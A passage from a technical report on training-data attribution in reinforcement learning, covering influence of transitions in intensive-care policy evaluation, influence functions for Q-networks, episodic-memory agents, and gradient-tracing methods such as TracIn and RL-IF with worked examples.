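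### Intensive-care records

The last experiment uses records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care admissions. Gottesman and colleagues used 346 patient stays to learn a policy and another 346, with 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it. Each state has 29 variables, including blood pressure, urine output, level of consciousness and past treatment. The 16 actions combine four doses of intravenous fluid with four doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. The policy takes the most common action among the 50 most similar states in the first set of stays.

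The reward depends mainly on the blood pressure at the next step. It is −1 at 40 mmHg and rises to 0 at 65 mmHg, with an allowance for patients whose urine output shows that a slightly low pressure is doing no harm. Future rewards are not discounted. An intensive-care doctor helped choose how much weight each variable has in the distance between states.

The analysis flagged six transitions. One of them, a single record out of 6,863, had a 29% influence on the estimate, according to the formula. It began with a sharp fall in blood pressure that nobody treated. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after. The doctor judged the reading to be either a measurement error or a brief, clinically unimportant episode. Replacing it with the last normal value, 80 mmHg, and repeating the analysis brought the transition's influence below the threshold.

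In another flagged transition, a patient suddenly deteriorated but received fluids only at the following step. The doctor attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers moved the two fluid treatments one step earlier, this transition also dropped below the threshold. They show the records of the other four flagged transitions but don't give the doctor's verdict on them.

Correcting a blood pressure reading is different from removing a transition. Each reading appears in the starting state of one transition and in the next state and reward of the transition before it, so correcting it changes both transitions and leaves both in the data.

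### What the clinician could and could not conclude

The doctor judged whether each flagged record was believable and found two that probably were not. Flagging is useful because nobody could check all 6,863 transitions by hand, and an estimate that depends on a faulty reading should not support a treatment decision.

The doctor could not conclude that the policy was safe or that the corrected estimate was accurate. The records may omit something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, such as how ill the patient looked to the clinician. Such an omission can slightly bias thousands of transitions without making any of them influential.

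The flagged transitions also do not explain why the policy recommends a treatment. The policy came from the other 346 stays, so removing an evaluation record cannot change its recommendations. To explain a recommendation, we would have to remove records from those 346 stays and see whether the most common action among the 50 neighbours changed.

The percentages also depend on where the reward scale has its zero, because their denominator is the size of the estimate. The rewards are never positive, so a next state with no neighbours gets the best possible value, zero, only because there are no data. The formula itself may be inaccurate here, because a stable patient's state can stay within the same neighbourhood for several steps, and without discounting these repeat visits have their full effect. The paper reports no comparison with refits, so some of the six transitions may not exceed 5%,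 and others that do may be missing.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel specifies how strongly the values at two points are correlated. To learn a Q-function this way, the method described in *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) treats each reward as a noisy measurement of the difference between two Q-values,

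rᵢ = Q(zᵢ) − γQ(zᵢ₊₁) + noise

where zᵢ is the state-action pair at step i. The resulting estimate is a sum over all visited points, each weighted by its similarity to the point of interest, as *Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Using Gaussian Process* (2018) shows for state values. The experiences thus stay visible in the Q-function.

If the kernel and the noise model stay fixed, the removal effect has a closed form. Let C be the covariance matrix of the observed rewards, c(z) the vector of their covariances with Q(z), and β = C⁻¹r, so that the estimate of Q(z) is c(z)ᵀβ. Removing reward j changes it by

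−[c(z)ᵀC⁻¹eⱼ] βⱼ/(C⁻¹)ⱼⱼ

where eⱼ selects column j. The ratio βⱼ/(C⁻¹)ⱼⱼ is the error we would make in predicting reward j from all the others. A reward that the others already predict perfectly has no removal effect, however close it is to the point of interest.

The answer depends on the noise model. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that when the Q-function is linear in given features, suitable noise models reproduce LSTD(λ) for different values of λ. If t1, t2 and t3 form one episode in that order, λ = 0 gives Q(A) = 0.833, while λ = 1 gives 0.633, the average of the three returns. With independent noise and almost no prior information, the process gives 0.098, the value that minimizes the squared TD errors.

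Large stores of experiences usually have to be compressed, which hides the individual experiences. The method in *Recursive Sparse Pseudo-input Gaussian Process SARSA* (2018) summarizes the data with a small set of artificial points and adjusts their positions to fit the rewards. Its estimate can be nearly identical to the one from the full data, but no artificial point corresponds to a particular experience. In *Generalized Reinforcement Learning* (Chiu and Huber, 2022), the agent keeps a limited set of "experience particles" and periodically revises it by random sampling. Deleting a particle shows how much the current estimate relies on it, but if the original experience had never happened, the agent might have kept different particles.

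### Retrieval weights in episodic memory

Some agents look up similar past situations in a memory and combine the values stored there. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) describes an Atari agent that stores up to 500,000 memories per action and averages the values of the 50 nearest, with more weight on closer ones. We can list the memories behind any Q-value along with their weights, and this list seems to explain the value without further analysis.

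A weight shows how much a memory counts in the average, but its removal effect also depends on what the other memories contain. If everything else stays fixed, removing memory j changes the average by

wⱼ × (average of the others − vⱼ)

where wⱼ is its weight and vⱼ its stored value. A memory with a weight of 0.9 has no effect if the others agree with it. One with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10 lowers the estimate by 0.9 if the others average 1. The agent also fills the empty place with the 51st nearest memory, which this formula leaves out.

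When an agent retrieves only the nearest memory, as in *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025), that memory has all the weight. If it is removed, the agent uses the next nearest memory, which may lead to the same action.

Removing a memory can change the estimate even if that memory has zero weight. *Fast and Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels via Non-Parametric Value Approximation* (Long, Blair and van Hoof, 2022) divides each neighbour's distance by that of the farthest neighbour retrieved, and its kernel then gives the farthest one a weight of zero. Suppose the agent retrieves three memories at distances 1, 2 and 3, and the first two have values of 1 and 0. The estimate is 0.72. If we delete the third memory and one at distance 6 replaces it, the weights of the first two become more equal and the estimate falls to 0.52.

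A stored value usually depends on more than one transition. Pritzel and colleagues store the sum of the next 100 discounted rewards plus a bootstrapped estimate of the return after that. If we delete one memory, its reward remains in the values of earlier memories from the same episode, and any value that was bootstrapped from it stays the same. To remove the experience completely, we would have to recompute all of these values.

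The effect of a removal also depends on how the memory combines repeated visits. In *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2025), the memory keeps only the highest return recorded for each state and action. Removing a visit with a lower return therefore leaves the stored value unchanged. Removing the visit with the highest return should lower the value to the second-highest return, but the memory has not kept that return, so we would need the original log to recover it.

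In other systems for language-model agents, retrieval is even weaker evidence of influence. *MemQ* (2026) ranks memories by both similarity and a learned Q-value for each memory. A high score means that a memory is relevant and has tended to be useful, but not necessarily that the agent would have acted differently without it.

The similarity measure can also be learned. Pritzel and colleagues' agent trains the network that turns a screen image into a point in memory, and *Memento* (2025) learns the kernel that compares a new situation with stored cases. Removing an experience from training would then change the distances between all the others. The formulas above leave out this effect, just as the linear formula leaves out changes in learned features.

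## Influence functions for neural Q-networks

A neural Q-function has no exact removal formula, because removing a transition would also change the features the network computes. As in the linear case, we can still estimate the effect to first order, using influence functions. These come from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

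### The formula for supervised learning

A supervised model minimizes its average loss over n examples, so the gradient of that average is zero at the solution. If we reduce the weight of example j slightly, the solution moves. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition tells us how fast it moves, and extrapolating to full removal gives

change in a prediction ≈ (1/n) × (gradient of the prediction)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of j's loss)

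where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The gradient on the right measures how hard example j was pulling on the weights. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other examples resist a move in that direction, and the gradient on the left converts the move into a change in the prediction.

Leaving the Hessian out of an influence estimate can make harmful training examples look helpful. When Koh and Liang left it out for a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help, but many of those images were harmful.

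They also compared the estimates with retraining. For logistic regression on 55,000 images, the two matched closely. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 images with the largest estimates. However, they retrained the network from its final weights, not from scratch, and later work found that this makes a large difference.

### The formula for a Q-network

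Let Qᵢ be the network's value for the state and action of transition i, and Q′ᵢ its value for the next state and the action used in the target, or zero if the episode ended. Q-learning treats the target as a constant when it adjusts the weights w, so training settles where

Σ δᵢ∇Qᵢ = 0

Here δᵢ is the TD error and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. If we reduce the weight of transition j from 1 to 1 − ε, the condition becomes

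Σ δᵢ∇Qᵢ − εδⱼ∇Qⱼ = 0

As ε grows, the weights must move to keep this true. Moving them changes each TD error in two ways, through Qᵢ and through the Q′ᵢ in its target, so the gradient of δᵢ is γ∇Q′ᵢ − ∇Qᵢ. It also changes ∇Qᵢ itself, at a rate given by the second derivatives ∇²Qᵢ. Differentiating at ε = 0 and collecting terms,

A (dw/dε) = −δⱼ∇Qⱼ, where A = Σ [∇Qᵢ(∇Qᵢ − γ∇Q′ᵢ)ᵀ − δᵢ∇²Qᵢ]

Extrapolating to ε = 1 gives the estimated removal effect on any Q-value:

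Q₋ⱼ(s, a) − Q(s, a) ≈ −∇Q(s, a)ᵀ A⁻¹ ∇Qⱼ δⱼ

For a linear Q-function, ∇Qᵢ is the feature vector fᵢ and the second derivatives are zero. A is then the matrix M of the linear fit, and the estimate is the earlier first-order formula −M⁻¹fⱼδⱼ, which leaves out the leverage correction.

It is tempting to apply Koh and Liang's formula directly to the squared TD error, with the targets held constant. This replaces A with

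H = Σ [∇Qᵢ∇Qᵢᵀ − δᵢ∇²Qᵢ]

and leaves out bootstrapping. In the running example, under the policy "always take A", the entry for action A is 3 in H but 1.2 in A. The estimated effect of removing t3 on Q(A) falls from +0.694 to +0.278, and that of t2 shrinks from −0.764 to −0.306. For a table, this version gives zero influence to every transition recorded in another state, so it would miss the causes of 15 of the 46 driving decisions described earlier.

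The mistake is easy to make in code because DQN programs usually mark the target as a constant so that gradients do not flow through it. We have to treat the target as a constant when computing δᵢ∇Qᵢ, but not when differentiating the result.

### Solving an asymmetric system

Networks have too many weights for us to store A, let alone invert it. Koh and Liang avoid this by solving one system of equations for each prediction, using only matrix-vector products, each of which takes about as much compute as a gradient. For an action gap, we follow the linear case but replace features with gradients. We solve Aᵀz = x once, and the estimate for transition j is −(zᵀ∇Qⱼ)δⱼ.

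One of their two solvers is the conjugate gradient method, which finds the solution by minimizing a bowl-shaped quadratic function. The method requires a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues. The matrix A is generally asymmetric, because a change in a Q-value spreads backwards along the recorded transitions but not forwards.

For example, a table might have two states with one transition each, where the first transition leads to the second state, the second ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. Raising the second transition's reward by 1 should raise the second state's value by 1 and the first state's value by 0.9. Raising the first transition's reward should change only the first state's value. The quadratic function depends only on the symmetric part of the matrix, which is the average of A and Aᵀ, and solving with that part gives the following results.

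| Reward raised by 1 | Change in first value, correct | Change in second value, correct | Change in first value, symmetric part | Change in second value, symmetric part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First transition | 1 | 0 | 1.254 | 0.564 |
| Second transition | 0.9 | 1 | 0.564 | 1.254 |

The symmetric part makes the first transition influence a state that never leads back to it. We can instead use a solver for asymmetric systems, such as GMRES, or apply conjugate gradients to the symmetric matrix AAᵀ. The second option squares the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, so a poorly conditioned system becomes much worse.

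Koh and Liang's other solver, LiSSA, adds up many small corrections, each computed from a random example or minibatch, and does not need A to be symmetric. With small enough steps, it converges on average if every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. This is also the condition for small TD updates to bring the weights back after a slight disturbance. LiSSA can still be inaccurate in practice, according to *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025).

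### Training that stops early

The derivation assumes that the updates balance exactly. Nickl and colleagues note that this may never happen in a deep network. It is even less likely while an agent is still collecting data, because each new transition changes the balance.

Suppose we stop the running example after three passes of averaging, when Q(A) is 0.653. Training to convergence would raise it by another 0.18 even if we removed nothing. If we repeat the same three passes without t3, Q(A) ends at 1.355, so the removal effect is +0.702. The influence formula estimates this effect as +0.544. Correcting for leverage would make the estimate much worse, at +3.27, because the correction assumes the agent has time to learn the full value of a loop with no exit.

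Like refitting, the formula describes only the current buffer. If we evaluate it for a transition that the buffer has overwritten, it estimates the effect of adding that transition back, with the sign reversed.

### Target networks that lag behind

Once the agent has fully converged, the target network has the same weights as the main network, so it doesn't change the formula. Before then, its lag delays part of the effect of removing an experience.

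We can see the effect by writing A = H − B, where B = γΣ∇Qᵢ∇Q′ᵢᵀ contains the bootstrapping. If repeated fitting converges,

A⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + H⁻¹BH⁻¹ + H⁻¹BH⁻¹BH⁻¹ + …

The first term is the effect with the old targets, and each later term adds the effect of one more copy of the weights, assuming the main network fully fits its targets between copies. For t3 in the running example, the estimate is 0.278 before the first copy, 0.444 after it and 0.544 after the second, and it converges to 0.694. If an agent has copied its weights only a few times since a transition arrived, the transition's influence will be smaller than the formula predicts.

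### A maximum that switches action

The derivative assumes that the best action in every next state stays the same, so it does not account for B becoming the better action when t2 is removed. In a network, a single removal can change the best action in many states at once, because the Q-values of all states depend on the same weights.

Koh and Liang had a similar problem with a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, and their influence estimates were far too large. When they replaced the corner with a smooth curve for the influence calculation only, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining rose to 0.95.

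For Q-learning, we could replace the maximum with t log Σ exp(Q/t), which approaches the maximum as t shrinks. Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of all the actions' Q-values, with more weight on actions with higher Q-values. This would help with near-ties but not with t2. In the trained Q-function, A leads B by 0.783, so B would get practically no weight at t = 0.001. A larger t would give B more weight but would also raise the targets, so the trained weights would no longer solve the equations.

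### Too many weights for the data

If a network has two million weights and the buffer holds a million transitions, the weights can move in many directions without changing the Q-value of any recorded transition. The first part of A is a sum of a million rank-one matrices, so its rank is at most one million, and its null space has at least half as many dimensions as there are weights. Even when A is invertible, tiny eigenvalues can make the estimates very large.

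The formula can also be wrong when the network matches every target exactly. All TD errors are then zero, so the formula gives every transition zero influence, but retraining without one of them could completely change its Q-value. For example, t4 has a TD error of zero but is the only evidence about action B.

The approximation is already poor when the numbers of weights and examples are similar. In *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, Cui (2026) studies linear models with convex losses in this range. In this setting, an example's influence depends on all the other examples, and the accurate formula uses the Hessian computed without that example. For squared error, this is equivalent to correcting for leverage.

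### A separately trained policy network

If a separate policy network chooses the actions, as in the agents of Hiraoka and colleagues, the targets depend on its weights θ as well as on w. Differentiating again gives

A (dw/dε) − C (dθ/dε) = −δⱼ∇Qⱼ, where C = γΣ∇Qᵢ(∂Q′ᵢ/∂θ)ᵀ

and the policy's own training supplies a second equation for dθ/dε. Leaving out C gives the influence under a frozen policy.

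That shortcut would be exact to first order if the policy chose the highest-valued action in every next state. At a smooth maximum, a small change in the action has no first-order effect on its value, so ∂Q′ᵢ/∂θ is zero. The error therefore depends on how far the policy's actions are from the best ones. Even the exact change in the Q-values would not determine what the agent does, because the policy network selects its actions.

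### Damping and Gauss-Newton approximations

The usual remedy for a singular matrix is damping, which adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for their convolutional network. Their Hessian is an average over the data, whereas A is a sum, so the equivalent λ for a million transitions would be 10,000.

Damping usually makes the system easier to solve, but it also shrinks the estimates. In the running example, adding 0.3 to the entry of 1.2 lowers the estimated effect of t3 from 0.694 to 0.556. In a network, damping shrinks the estimated parameter changes most in the directions that the data constrain least, so it can also change which transitions rank highest. If A has an eigenvalue close to −λ, damping makes the system harder to solve, because the two nearly cancel.

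A second remedy is the Gauss-Newton approximation, which drops the second derivatives of the network. For a Q-network it leaves

G = Σ ∇Qᵢ(∇Qᵢ − γ∇Q′ᵢ)ᵀ

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that in supervised learning, the omitted term becomes negligible when the network's errors are close to zero. But TD errors may not be small after training if rewards or next states are random. The omitted term still cancels if the TD errors average to zero at every recorded state-action pair, because ∇²Qᵢ depends only on the state and action. The errors could plausibly average to zero in a small task that revisits the same states, but this is much less plausible when the agent observes images and rarely sees the same one twice.

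In supervised learning with a convex loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix also has no negative eigenvalues. This is not guaranteed for a Q-network. In the one-feature example from the linear case, transition p contributes −0.8 to the matrix.

Most software for large networks simplifies the Gauss-Newton matrix further. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's block of the matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. EK-FAC corrects the scale of this approximation in each direction. When applied to a Q-network without changes, these methods treat the targets as fixed, so their approximation leaves out bootstrapping.

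It is still unclear how much such simplifications reduce the accuracy of influence estimates. In small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, Hong and colleagues found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores, and that K-FAC's incorrect scales caused most of the error. But in *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues report that correcting the scales did not clearly improve attribution in their language models.

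### Refitting only the last layer

The last layer of a DQN is linear. If we freeze the earlier layers, the outputs of the last hidden layer become fixed features, and the closed-form removal for linear Q-functions applies, including the leverage correction. With 256 hidden units and four actions, only 1,024 weights and four biases need to be fitted.

The first step is to refit the last layer to the full buffer with LSTD, using the greedy actions of the trained network. The refitted Q-values should be close to the original ones. If the refit already changes the decision we want to explain, the removal effects will describe a different agent from the trained one.

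The result is exact only for those fixed features. Training on a crash may have shaped the features to distinguish the edge of the road from the lane markings, and the refit would keep that distinction after we deleted the crash from the data.

Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, tested a similar shortcut on two models that predict from a table of labelled examples supplied with each query. They fitted a ridge regression to the models' internal features and compared its scores with the effect of leaving each example out. Over 38 datasets, the average rank correlations were 0.79 and 0.67. The 0.67 came from scoring each example by its influence on its own prediction. Scoring by influence on other queries, which is closer to explaining a decision, gave only 0.33.

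Their models are also a favourable case because the examples never train the network, and removing one of 4,096 changed the features by only about 0.5%. In a Q-network, however, each transition helps train the features over many updates.

### What influence functions estimate in deep networks

By 2020, studies had found that influence estimates in deep networks often differed from the results of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues investigated why in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and compared the estimated changes in test loss with the actual changes. The table gives the correlations for image classifiers trained on handwritten digits.

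| Network | Retrained from the initial weights | Retrained from the final weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, each figure is uncertain, but neither kind of retraining comes close to the last column.

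Bae and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to three causes. A network retrained from its initial weights may reach a different solution from one that continues from its final weights. Damping penalizes movement away from the final weights. If training stopped early, retraining from the final weights also includes the effect of training for longer. Extrapolating along a straight line and solving the equations approximately caused much smaller errors, although the extrapolation error grew sharply when they removed many examples together.

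For squared error, the proximal Bregman response is the result of training the network to reproduce its own current predictions on all the data, while pushing it away from the label of the example in question and penalizing changes to the weights. Only the push away from that label changes the network, so it doesn't matter whether the original training had converged.

We can set up a similar experiment for a Q-network. We first replace every recorded reward with the one that would make the current TD error zero. The trained weights then solve the equations exactly, and the second-derivative term disappears. Next, we subtract a small multiple of transition j's original update, δⱼ∇Qⱼ, and penalize movement of the weights. As that multiple increases from zero, the weights initially change at the rate −(G + λI)⁻¹∇Qⱼδⱼ, which is the damped Gauss-Newton estimate.

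That estimate therefore describes how the Q-values would shift if the trained network partly unlearned one transition, passed the change on through bootstrapping and otherwise kept what it had learned. This is a reasonable question to ask about a decision, but the estimate differs from the removal effect because it holds fixed the features the transition helped to form and the later data the agent collected because of it.

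Some later studies check their estimates against the proximal Bregman response rather than a retrained network. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) does this for the influence of groups of examples. Close agreement with the proximal Bregman response shows that the calculation is accurate, but it doesn't show that the network would have learned something different without the data.

Agreement with retraining is also hard to measure because retraining is noisy. According to *f-INE* (2025), the order of the training data can change influence scores considerably. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* describes an experiment with a small regression network in which the correlation with leave-one-out retraining was close to zero. Averaging over a very large number of runs revealed tiny but real effects, which an estimate that follows the training path could detect.

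Kreer, Wu and Adam (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, sample many slightly different sets of weights around the trained ones and measure how the losses on two examples vary together, which avoids inverting the Hessian. They report state-of-the-art predictions of retraining experiments. But their method needs a loss to sample from, and the TD updates of a Q-network are not the gradient of any fixed loss. Freezing the targets would provide a fixed loss but would again leave out bootstrapping.

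Influence scores can also be useful even when they don't predict the effect of removing any single example. Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that the models learned it from those sentences. The sentences that influence scores ranked highest were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. For a driving agent, a high-ranking transition could similarly come from the right junction but not be the crash that taught the agent to brake.

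### The missing test on Q-networks

No published work appears to compare influence functions for a neural Q-network with retraining the network without a given transition. Hiraoka and colleagues define leave-one-out retraining for Q-networks but only estimate how long it would take. Liu and colleagues estimate leave-one-out effects for reinforcement learning policies, not Q-networks, and do so by following the training path.

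*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024) is closer to this report's subject. It uses influence functions to find the small changes to medical and control data that would most distort a policy's estimated return, and finds five common evaluation methods highly vulnerable. This supports using influence to look for weak points in policy evaluation. However, an attacker needs only a change that does a lot of damage, while explaining a Q-function requires the sign and size of the effect of removing one particular transition on one action gap.

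*CUPID* (2025) applies influence functions to robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. Imitation has fixed targets, so the matrix inverted in the influence calculation is an ordinary Hessian, and the method assumes that all its eigenvalues are positive. The results provide little evidence about Q-networks, where the targets change during training and the matrix is asymmetric.

We could test these estimates directly on a small task by freezing a buffer, training a small Q-network on it to convergence, and removing transitions one at a time in paired runs like those described earlier. We would then compare the measured changes in the action gap with the estimates from A, from H and from a last-layer refit. This would show how much of the error comes from leaving out bootstrapping and how much from treating the features as fixed.

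## Tracing gradients through training

Gradient tracing follows the updates the agent made during training, whereas influence functions start from the trained network and estimate how its solution would shift. Gradient tracing therefore doesn't need training to have converged, and it can cover transitions that the buffer has since overwritten. The simplest version adds up the immediate effect of each update. More accurate versions also carry each change forward through later updates.

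### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn for supervised models. When a model trains on one example at a time, each update changes the loss on a given test example, and TracIn attributes that change to the training example used for the update. In this ideal form, the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the test example's loss.

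Measuring the test loss after every update would be slow, and we would have to choose the test example before training. For small steps, the test loss falls by about the learning rate times the dot product of the gradients of the training example's loss and the test example's loss. In a small digit classifier, these estimates correlated at 0.978 with the actual changes at each step.

The practical version uses only saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

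score = Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(wₖ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₖ, z′)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the test example, ℓ is the loss, and ηₖ and wₖ are the learning rate and weights at checkpoint k. The formula assumes that training uses each example exactly once between checkpoints.

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether TracIn could find wrong labels. They changed 10% of the labels in an image dataset and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. This shows that TracIn is good at detecting outliers, but the test did not compare its scores with the effects of removing images from the training data.

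### TracIn for a TD update

In a minibatch of b transitions, transition j adds (α/b)δⱼ∇Qⱼ to the weights of a Q-network, where α is the learning rate. Let x be the gradient of the quantity we want to explain. For a Q-value, x is ∇Q(s, a), and for an action gap it is ∇Q(s, A) − ∇Q(s, B). TracIn then estimates

removal effect ≈ −Σ (α/b) δⱼ (xᵀ∇Qⱼ)

where the sum covers every use of the transition, with the TD error and gradients taken at the time of that use. The influence-function estimate, −xᵀA⁻¹∇Qⱼδⱼ, contains the same gradients and TD error but has an inverse matrix where TracIn has only the learning rate.

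The checkpoint version suits a replay buffer poorly. With a million transitions and minibatches of 32, the agent uses each transition once per 31,250 updates on average. If we save a checkpoint every 31,250 updates, random sampling will skip about 37% of the transitions between consecutive checkpoints and use others several times. It is better to log how many times the agent uses each transition between checkpoints and multiply each checkpoint's term by that count. The log also prevents us from crediting a transition at checkpoints saved before the agent recorded it.

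### What later updates do to a change

TracIn does not account for how later updates alter the change an earlier update made. In the running example, suppose the agent uses t2, t1 and t3 in that order, with step sizes of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

| Transition | Immediate change in Q(A) | TracIn removal effect | Replay removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| t2 | +1.000 | −1.000 | −0.633 |
| t1 | −0.050 | +0.050 | +0.033 |
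| t3 | −0.317 | +0.317 | +0.317 |

TracIn's estimate for t3 is correct because no update followed it. The update on t2 raised Q(A) by 1, but the update on t1 then moved Q(A) halfway to a new target. Because that target bootstraps from Q(A), it included 0.9 of the increase, so 0.95 remained after the update. The update on t3 kept two thirds of that, leaving 0.633. If t1's target had not depended on Q(A), only a third of the original increase would have remained.

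TracIn also misses the effect of a transition on decisions in other states. In a tabular Q-function, the gradients of two different entries have a dot product of zero, so TracIn gives a score of zero to every transition recorded in a different state from the decision, as does an influence function with frozen targets.

With shared features, later updates can also amplify a change. In the one-feature example from the linear case, transition p leads from a state with feature 1 to a state with feature 2. Raising the weight by 1 raises the first state's value by 1 but its target by 1.8. An update on p with a step size of 0.1 increases that change to 1.08, and ten such updates increase it to 2.16. In a table, the largest change can never grow in this way.

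Pruthi and colleagues present TracIn as an explanation of how the loss changed between the start and end of training, not as an estimate of a removal effect. They consider this the better thing to measure when a dataset contains near copies, because deleting one copy may change nothing. Suppose an agent crashes twice in the same way, each crash has a target of −100, the step size is 0.5 and the value starts at zero. The first crash lowers the value to −50 and the second lowers it to −75. Removing either one leaves −50, so each removal effect is 25, and the two add up to 50 rather than the full drop of 75. TracIn credits the first crash with 50 of the drop and the second with 25, which accounts for all of it. However, the crashes are identical, and the first gets more credit only because the agent used it first.

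The ideal version assumes that each update uses a single example and no momentum, an assumption the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. With momentum, part of each gradient keeps moving the weights in later updates, so the immediate change understates the example's full effect.

### Attribution within one round of PPO

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies TracIn to agents trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method that learns action probabilities rather than Q-values. In each round of PPO, the agent fills a buffer using its current policy, trains on that buffer for several passes and then discards it.

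The unit of attribution is one record in this buffer. A record contains the state, action and reward, the probability the agent gave to the action, an estimate of the state's value, and an estimate of the action's advantage. The advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Hu and colleagues measure each record's influence on two targets:

- For an action, the target is log π(a|s), the log of the probability that the policy takes action a in state s.
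- For the return, it is the average of log π(a|s) times the estimated advantage, over the records in the buffer. This average rises when better-than-average actions become more likely.

The first target is analogous to a Q-function's action gap. Both scores cover only the round in which the agent collected the record.

The records that most harmed the return target had inaccurate advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a small grid task, Hu and colleagues compared these estimates with averages over many simulated continuations. Many of the harmful records' estimates had the wrong sign, such as a large positive advantage for a poor action. A misleading bootstrapped target could plausibly cause similar harm in Q-learning, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

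They also followed how a simulated driver learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those where the driver slowed down with a good result or did something else with a bad one, whatever the traffic situation. Later, the most influential records came from situations like the one being explained. Near convergence, most scores were close to zero and mostly noise. Scoring only the last buffer would therefore reveal little about where the behaviour came from, because the important records belonged to earlier rounds.

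In a direct test of the scores, removing one round's records with negative influence on the return and training again from the start of that round generally produced policies that earned higher returns. Filtering in every round let agents match standard PPO's performance in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. In training a language model to produce less toxic text, it cut the total running time to about a quarter. Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some, probably because the records' effects do not simply add up.

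Selecting data requires a less informative score than estimating a removal effect does. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) choose training prompts for language models by the cosine similarity of two policy gradients. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced the number of training steps by a factor of 2.66 while using a tenth of the data in each stage. Cosine similarity discards the lengths of the gradients, so we could not use it to determine whether a transition changed an action gap by 0.01 or by 10.

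### Carrying a change into later rounds

In RL-IF, Liu and colleagues follow each change to the end of training. They remove one use of a record from one minibatch and track the resulting change in the weights, Δ. For a PPO loss ℓ, the change starts as (η/b)∇ℓ, because the removed record no longer pushes the weights in the opposite direction. Each later update then transforms it:

Δ ← (I − (η/b)H)Δ + SΔ₀

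H is the sum of the Hessians of the losses in the minibatch, and Δ₀ is the change in the weights at the start of the round. At the end, the estimated removal effect is the dot product of Δ and the gradient of the target.

The first term, the optimization part, accounts for the altered network starting each update from different weights and so computing different gradients even on the same data. The second term, the sampling part, accounts for the change in the data itself, because the weights at the start of a round determine the policy that collects that round's data. S contains the gradient of each record's loss multiplied by the sensitivity of the record's probability to those weights. The sampling part is zero in the round where the removal takes place, because the agent has already collected that data.

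RL-IF-opt keeps only the optimization part, so it estimates a replay effect. RL-IF-full keeps both parts and estimates a recollection effect. In practice, Liu and colleagues approximate the sensitivity of a record's probability with the sensitivity of the action's probability in the recorded state. This leaves out changes in how often the agent reaches that state.

Computing Δ separately for every record would take too long. Instead, a single backward pass gives every score. It starts from the gradient of the target and carries this vector backwards through the updates, multiplying it by each update's matrix. A record's score is the dot product of its gradient and the vector carried back to the update that used the record. TracIn omits the multiplications by the update matrices.

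The omission matters more over more rounds of training. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, some records that steadied the craft looked harmful after one round but were helpful over several. Liu and colleagues also removed single records and retrained, keeping the later data fixed. TracIn's estimates agreed well with the results after one round but not over more rounds, while RL-IF's agreement declined only slowly over the five rounds tested.

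### How well the scores predict retraining

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, measures how well influence scores predict the effects of removing groups of data:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data.
2. Add up the influence scores in each subset to predict the effect of removing it.
3. Retrain without each subset and measure the actual effect.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and measurements, which compares only their ranks.

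An LDS of 1 means that the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means no relation. The LDS does not measure whether the predicted effects have the right size. It also tests sums of scores, so large errors in the scores of single records can cancel.

Liu and colleagues used groups of records because one record's effect is usually tiny compared with the variation between training runs. They trained PPO agents for two consecutive rounds on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking robots. For each of 100 subsets of 4,096 samples, they retrained 32 times, let the altered agents collect their own later data, and averaged the change in the target. The table gives the mean and standard error over three seeds.

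| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF-opt | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
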